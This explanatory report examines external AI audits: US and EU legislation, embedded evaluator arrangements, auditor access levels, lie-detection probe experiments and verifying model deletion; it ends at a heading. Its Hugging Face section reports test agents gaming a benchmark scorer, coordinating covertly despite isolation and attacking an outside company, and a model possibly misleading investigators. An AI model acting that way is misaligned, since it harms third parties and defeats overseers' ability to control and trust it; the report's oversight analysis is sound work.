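In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. One section would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, license independent verification organisations. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, large developers would have to hire one of them to check compliance and assess whether their safety measures were adequate. The news site ArcaMax reported that the verifiers would do this twice a year and send the results to CAISI, and that developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements.

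Six members of the House then turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on July 23. The bill creates two kinds of audit. One is a yearly compliance audit of "large" frontier developers, meaning those that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It closely resembles the Illinois audit, except that the bill expressly gives the auditor access to records, personnel and systems.

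"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. The compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, even if that framework was poor. The licensed organisation would assess whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than compliance, and two competent organisations could easily disagree about it.

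The licensed organisation would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time so that the company could not soften them before the government saw them. Officials could see the unredacted report and order an extra assessment to check earlier findings. The organisation would have to disclose in its report any material limit on its access. The company would still choose the organisation, although the licensing rules are supposed to ensure its independence from the AI industry.

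In return, the bill would protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. This might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it also removes the threat of lawsuits, one of the pressures that make accountants careful. Enforcement would depend more on the government's power to revoke licences. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had assessed proved inadequately protected and the organisation had missed the problem.

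Both federal proposals would override state law. Newsweek reports that the Great American AI Act would block state and local laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no such time limit. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of the laws this override targets. If courts upheld the override, Illinois might never conduct its first audit.

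Supporters of a national law can argue that a developer shouldn't have to satisfy a different auditor in every state. The Illinois Senate's text partly addresses this by allowing companies to comply through a federal law with equivalent or stricter audit and reporting requirements. OpenAI has backed the matching state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In September, OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. That general endorsement of federal rules doesn't necessarily extend to every clause of the two proposals.

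The override has opponents in both parties. Republican Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Great American AI Act was still an unintroduced draft in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) page shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will have to start again.

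### Would any of this let an auditor check a deletion?

None of these laws and bills expressly requires a company to destroy a model or remove data from one, and none creates an audit to check whether it has. The audits they do create could also miss a model that should have been deleted. For example, if a court ordered a developer to delete a model trained on unlawfully obtained photos, the developer could secretly keep a copy and still pass an Illinois audit if it protected that copy as its safety framework promises.

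Many companies would be exempt from the American audits because their models are too small. Everalbum's face-recognition models, for example, were far below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A small model can still contain a lot of information about people's faces, so a threshold designed around catastrophic risk makes little sense for checking deletion.

The EU can have a model withdrawn or recalled, but the company can comply with either measure and keep the weights. The AI Act defines both terms for AI systems. A withdrawal is meant to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall is meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A company that keeps the weights might then sell the model outside the EU, train a successor on its outputs, or return it to the EU market once the Commission is satisfied.

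Withdrawing a product without destroying it is sensible for product safety, because a carmaker that recalls cars with faulty brakes can repair and return them. An order to destroy a model built from unlawfully obtained data is meant to stop the company from benefiting from that data, and the company can still benefit from a copy it uses privately. An inspector can check a withdrawal by trying to buy access to the model, but checking destruction means searching for copies that nobody is selling.

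The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the same limitation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including its use inside the company. By default, the order would also cover any version made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, as well as later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Someone drafting a destruction order could usefully copy this clause, but it would not cover a student model distilled before the order unless the Secretary named that model separately. The orders are temporary. A final order lapses after 90 days unless renewed, and the Secretary must lift it once the danger has passed. The company would be expected to keep its model in the meantime.

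The bill requires the developer to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft of them, within 72 hours. That could alert a regulator to a copy outside the company's control. The Illinois Senate's text requires a report only if the access or theft leads to death or bodily injury, so most stolen copies would go unreported.

The EU's evaluation powers come closest to what a deletion auditor needs. With access to the weights and hosting infrastructure, an evaluator could look for leftover copies and test a model for traces of particular data. But the AI Act doesn't require companies to erase a person's data from a model, so the Commission couldn't open an evaluation just to check whether a company had obeyed a data-protection authority.

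The Commission may have one indirect way to check that a model has been deleted. A company under pressure over a systemic risk could offer to destroy its model, and the Commission could make that commitment binding. The July regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case if a company breaks such a commitment, and the Commission could then try to investigate under Article 92. But Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a company could argue that this doesn't entitle evaluators to search every backup and laptop for a model it says it has deleted.

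Existing audit records might offer modest help in checking a deletion. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would both require developers to keep unredacted compliance reports while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. An investigator could compare an old report with the inventory a company produced after a deletion order, and ask about any model missing from the inventory.

States could also pass a law specifically for deletion audits. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow one based on privacy, because its override covers only catastrophic risk and exempts generally applicable laws. The Great American AI Act's broader override could block a state law written specifically for AI developers, even if the law's only purpose was to verify court-ordered deletions.

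## What have outside auditors been allowed to do so far?

Most outsiders who have examined large AI models were invited by the developer, who usually agreed on the questions with them in advance and kept the right to remove confidential details from their report. Within those limits, access has grown quickly, from testing a model shortly before its release to working inside the company for months, but none of these arrangements has covered the deletion of a model.

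### Tests before release

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability. For GPT-5, the capabilities they assessed included hacking, deception and planning laboratory experiments. OpenAI describes this work as a supplement to its own tests under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

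In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the British and American government AI institutes among its outside testers, along with three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It gave outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release.

The British body, now called the UK AI Security Institute, answers to the government, so its tests are closer to a public audit than the private organisations' work is. But OpenAI says it granted the early access as part of consulting outside experts. That puts the institute in a weaker position than the European Commission, which can fine a provider for refusing access.

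Testing a nearly finished model also misses a lot, for several reasons listed in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't learn about by questioning the model. Models may also recognise that someone is testing them.

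METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got deeper access in early 2026. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

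### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them worked out how to exchange messages through a shared software repository, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

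OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an independent research group, to investigate a breach. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation of the breach and points out that the breach did not trigger California's reporting duties.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Two of the three investigators came from METR, and the third was a Redwood researcher on contract to METR. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on July 29. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour.

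The investigation's scope did not include the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after the agreed period ended on July 13. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem.

OpenAI originally planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they complained in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

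To see what was still missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a record of slightly over 90% of that activity.

The investigators couldn't query the unreleased research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request more datasets, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

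The investigators were allowed to do less than METR had wanted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry should include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators interviewed staff and got most of the transcripts, but they could not run the main model, and the agreed scope did not cover how its behaviour had arisen in training.

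METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed them because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), too long for three people to read. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

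OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It let them quote only 30 snippets of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to OpenAI included more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

The investigators also knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing future access.

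Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two reports published on August 26, a 91-page one from METR and Redwood and a 37-page one from OpenAI. OpenAI's report also covers the events before and after the attack. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the public has only OpenAI's word for much of the wider account.

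### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The company also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

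Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools, and Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto a report, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive information.

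On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR says at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's reading of material they can't see.

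Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which gives it some protection against financial dependence on Anthropic.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

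METR's lack of legal authority is the more serious problem for a public audit. METR could hire more people or move to another building, but it can't give itself a legal right to stay. Bank supervisors have that right, so Amodei's comparison is generous to Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named the four organisations it had chosen, each with its own task.

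| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying models' internal activity | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
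| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Relevant checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

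Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. It also decides whether to grant requests for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

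Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a large gap, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so somebody with authority over the company should at least see them.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's explanation quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

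Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before it dismissed him in the autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

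OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to work more closely with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but agrees that it falls short of what Altman promised.

Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, but that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so it is better described as a consultant than an auditor, though its work may be useful.

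### How much should the public see?

The companies and the evaluators agree that outsiders should see some confidential material. They disagree about how much the public should see afterwards.

Anthropic argues that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power. It proposes that evaluators see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. Goyal and colleagues add that even querying a model can help someone copy it or extract its training data. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, one of seven principles that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is sensible if the problem is a security hole that attackers could use.

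Evaluators have sometimes accepted these arguments after seeing the hidden material. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR considered five redactions and judged that disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

The November assessment was a harder case because METR was studying how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and the best evidence was likely to be information competitors would want. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

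*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the strongest argument for openness. Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack, writes that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An accountant can publish a short opinion because readers know which rules the accounts had to meet. Without such rules, a short opinion only tells readers what one group of experts believes, and other researchers need the evidence to develop better standards. METR has also been cautious about the word, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR never intended to claim it had audited anything.

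As a partial compromise, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", the companies let Apollo, METR and Transluce disclose that a company's restrictions affected the auditors' conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of Apollo's agreement. The right prevents a company from passing off a heavily censored report as complete, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence.

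The companies have a good case for keeping technical details secret, but a much weaker case for deciding themselves which details qualify. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but not to anyone outside the organisation. A regulator with the full report could settle such disputes without publishing the details, which is one advantage of the FRONTIER Act's plan to let officials see unredacted reports.

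### Has anyone examined a deletion?

The published terms of these arrangements don't mention checking whether a company has deleted a model or removed data from one. The Hugging Face investigation came closest. The investigators noted that they couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI stated that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". The investigators reported this as OpenAI's statement, and their seven questions did not include verifying it.

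Encrypting a model doesn't delete it, because anyone with the key and a copy of the file can restore it. The investigators also noted that the research model might have contributed to OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models, but this too was out of scope.

The newer arrangements give evaluators some of what a deletion auditor would need, including checkpoints and training records. But at OpenAI they see only what the company selects, which leaves the completeness problem unsolved. If an employee told Apollo that a supposedly deleted model was still on a backup server, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the copy itself. METR's team at Anthropic is better placed, since people who use a company's internal tools for months might notice such a model still in use, though they probably wouldn't notice an idle copy.

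The Hugging Face investigators' check for missing transcripts is a more promising precedent. It worked because they had two records of the same events, the messages and the transcripts, and could use one to find gaps in the other. A deletion auditor could similarly compare a company's list of deleted checkpoints with its storage and training logs, as long as the company had not altered both.

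## How much access, data and computing power does an auditor need?

For years, most companies gave outside auditors only black-box access to their models. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. Developers that know the questions can also game the test. One bad output is enough to prove that a fault exists, but an auditor can't rule out faults with any finite number of good outputs.

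With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is much more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also look for information in the model's internal activity. For example, to test whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, an auditor can check whether any classifier can tell from this activity if a user is liberal or conservative. If none can, Casper and colleagues regard that as stronger evidence against pandering than a set of even-handed answers. Training the model further on a few examples sometimes brings back abilities that the developer had only suppressed, so this method is useful for checking a deletion.

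An earlier "auditing game" cited by Goyal and colleagues supports this view. A team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Querying a system shows how it behaves in practice, works for any model design, and exposes less of the developer's property. Their position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, but it leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

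Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators also need information about the model, and time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

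- AL1 allows queries, including to versions without safety training, and basic facts such as the topics the training data covers.
- AL2 adds the probabilities of possible next words, further training on the evaluator's own data, and details of how the company ran its tests.
- AL3 adds full internal activity and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the company's complete test reports.

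These levels describe what an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how much readers can rely on the conclusions. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

Charnock and colleagues say that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, because an auditor who can see word probabilities needs fewer queries to get precise results. But they conclude that one kind of access doesn't appear to replace another. For example, some backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, would be very hard to find through queries even for an auditor with the full training data. They base this on existing research and company practice, and ran no experiments.

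### Measuring what each resource adds

Goyal and colleagues did run experiments, varying three resources together: model access (*ℓ*), data (*n*) and computing power (*p*). Data means the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor. Computing power means the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that carries out the audit. If *S* is the information the auditor has obtained and *ψ* is the fact the auditor wants to know, the probe *h* produces an estimate:

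estimate of *ψ* = *h*(*S*).

The method works as follows:

1. Choose the fact to measure and a way to score the estimates.
2. Collect examples for which the right answer is known, and set some aside for testing.
3. Pick one combination of *ℓ*, *n* and *p*, train a probe with only those resources, and score it on the test examples.
4. Repeat this for every combination on a grid, try different probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
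5. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well.

Each level curve joins combinations of resources that give the same score. If a curve passes through both a point with much data and little access and a point with little data and much access, an auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the data axis, extra data makes no difference. A better probe might always exist, so each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with those resources.

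At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's output. The next level adds a raw score or word probabilities, and later levels add the activity of the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. At each level, the researchers add a new block to the probe and freeze the earlier ones, so the probe keeps what it learned at lower levels.

### Fairness, manipulated answers and lies

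For a fairness audit, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each takes five numbers, one of which marks membership of a group, and outputs yes or no. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap:

gap = |share of yes outputs in group 1 − share of yes outputs in group 0|.

A classifier that outputs yes for 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers and tested it on 253 others. They measured its mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true gaps.

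Larger probes cut this error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Increasing the number of queries, up to 100 per estimate, cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the classifier's internal activity cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and the main difficulty in estimating it is noise. If both groups' true rates were near 50%, a direct comparison using two queries per group would have a standard error of 0.5. With 50 queries per group, it would be 0.1.

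Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. To test this case, the researchers trained 1,500 similar classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes returned the classifier's response to a different input. They chose the substitute so that the yes-or-no answer flipped but the classifier's confidence stayed about the same. They scored how well the probe detected these swaps by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

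When the probe could see only the yes-or-no answer, the AUC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Adding the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. With this added access, more queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but a larger probe rarely did.

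The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant where the substitute input did not have to match the original in confidence, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection.

The third experiment looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from the existing Liars' Bench dataset. In each, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

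Given only the text of the reply, the largest probe had an average AUC of 0.70 after training on 100 transcripts and 0.86 after 3,000. Adding word probabilities and the hidden layer nearest the output raised these figures to 0.92 and 0.98. Deeper layers added little. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUC by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes.

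### When can data replace access?

The table compares two auditors of the same language model. One has many transcripts and the word probabilities but cannot see any hidden layers. The other has few transcripts but can also see one hidden layer. The figures are average AUCs for the largest probe in Goyal and colleagues' lie experiment.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
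|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |

For Mistral, an auditor with extra data but no access to hidden layers did better than one with that access. For Gemma the two auditors tied, and for Qwen the auditor without access was far behind. A law that set one access requirement for every model could therefore require too much of some developers and too little of others.

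These results qualify Charnock and colleagues' view that kinds of access can't replace one another. More queries or computing power can replace access, but only when the outputs contain the evidence and the auditor just has to separate it from noise. With the swapped yes-or-no answers, the outputs contain no evidence, so the auditor still needs other access.

More access can also give an auditor false confidence. With all the data and layers, the lie probes averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. When models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from users who stated harmful intentions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. On average, extra training data made this problem slightly worse for probes that used hidden layers, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie.

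The experiments have other limits. The fairness and manipulation tests used tiny classifiers, and only the lie test used large language models. Even with the deepest access, the auditor saw only the model's internal activity and could not inspect its weights or gradients or train it further, which Casper and colleagues consider important. The experiments measured computing power by the size of the probe, so they don't show how much an auditor would need to retrain a language model for comparison, which takes far more.

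None of the experiments tested deletion. The method also needs examples with known answers, so a similar study of unlearning would need many models for which the researchers knew whether the data's influence was gone. Producing these models takes little computing power for a classifier with five inputs but a great deal for a large language model.

### Which deletion claims need which evidence?

Queries alone can test whether a product still outputs the listed material, which may be all that an order to suppress it requires. More queries do help here. If a model reproduces a newspaper passage with probability *q* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* attempts is

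1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If a model produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts on average, an auditor has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. But if a filter blocks the passage completely, no number of attempts will reveal that the model can still produce it.

An auditor needs deeper access to check a claim that the data no longer influences the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) treats queries as the most basic level of assurance, because information can remain in a model's internal representations after the model stops producing the forgotten content. White-box access lets an auditor look for those traces. However, the lie experiment suggests that a probe that finds traces left by one unlearning method may miss those left by another.

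An auditor also needs the earlier checkpoint to check some claims, such as a company's claim that it removed the forget set's influence from a model but kept the retain set's. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) distinguishes an evaluator who sees only the released model's outputs or losses (its prediction errors) from an authorised auditor who also has the earlier checkpoint and can measure the change for each record. A white-box auditor can also examine how the weights changed. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) bases its definition of auditability on how well a statistic calculated from the models before and after the change separates the forget set from the retain set.

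This creates a practical problem, because somebody has to keep the old checkpoint until the audit is over. A regulator could hold it in sealed storage, but would then have to delete its copy too. The auditor also needs to know it is the right checkpoint, because a dishonest company could supply a different model, much as the simulated developer swapped answers. One safeguard would be to record a cryptographic hash of the weights before unlearning begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code.

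To check that every copy of a model is gone, an auditor needs storage inventories, backup logs and records of transfers to other companies, because no level of access to the model itself can show this. Charnock and colleagues' access levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities. AL1 already includes checkpoints, but even AL3, the highest level, doesn't include these records. A regulator that used the levels for a destruction order would miss the most important evidence.

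*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigators by their access to both the model and records. Its typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator that arrives after an incident and depends on the model's owner for any further access. Such a regulator is poorly placed to check a deletion, so a deletion order should secure access to the records before deletion begins.

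### Giving access safely

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A model's word probabilities can help someone work out its size and architecture, and deeper access may let them reconstruct some of its weights. Training data can include trade secrets and personal data. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them.

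Casper and colleagues suggest a secure room for auditors who work on the company's premises. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since it has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, meaning people who see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything an auditor opens.

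Auditors can also work remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one proposal described by Casper and colleagues, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits them for the developer to run on the real model and data. Some results would still let an auditor calculate the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

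*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that such arrangements protect the developer but not the auditor, because the developer has to read and approve the auditor's code. This would be a serious weakness in a deletion audit, because a company that learned which 500 records the auditor planned to test could suppress only those.

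A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. One party starts the enclave, which produces a signed hash of the software it is running.
2. Both parties check that the hash matches the software they agreed on.
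3. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the test questions, both encrypted. Each party approves the code that will run, parts of which can stay hidden if the enclave restricts what they can do.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys its memory key.

The technique has advanced quickly. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, in which the test took less than two hours. The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of test data. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* reported that it was still unknown whether such hardware could handle models with billions of parameters. By November 2026, Trask and colleagues had tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5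 Flash Lite on private safety questions, and they cite a computing overhead of less than 5%.

The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because they couldn't inspect all of its code and Google's own service verified the enclave's signed report. The largest models will also need many linked machines. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

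An enclave would let a deletion auditor keep the choice of test records secret, and a hash of the weights could help show that the company had supplied the right model. But the enclave holds only what the company loads into it, so it can't reveal copies stored elsewhere. To look for those, the auditor needs the company's storage records, which the company may refuse to hand over. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. In a deletion audit, the auditor could at least refuse to certify that the model has been deleted.

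## When have regulators ordered models deleted, and what proof did they accept?

Since 2019, the FTC has ordered at least seven companies to delete models or algorithms as well as data, and it has generally accepted a sworn statement from the company as proof. European privacy regulators can also order a company to erase a model, and they can inspect its premises and computers to see whether it has complied.

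Lawyers call the American remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement normally means that a wrongdoer hands over its profits, but here the company destroys whatever it built with unlawfully obtained data. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, an FTC commissioner who helped popularise the term in 2021, reasoned that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or any algorithm it develops with them.

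### The American orders

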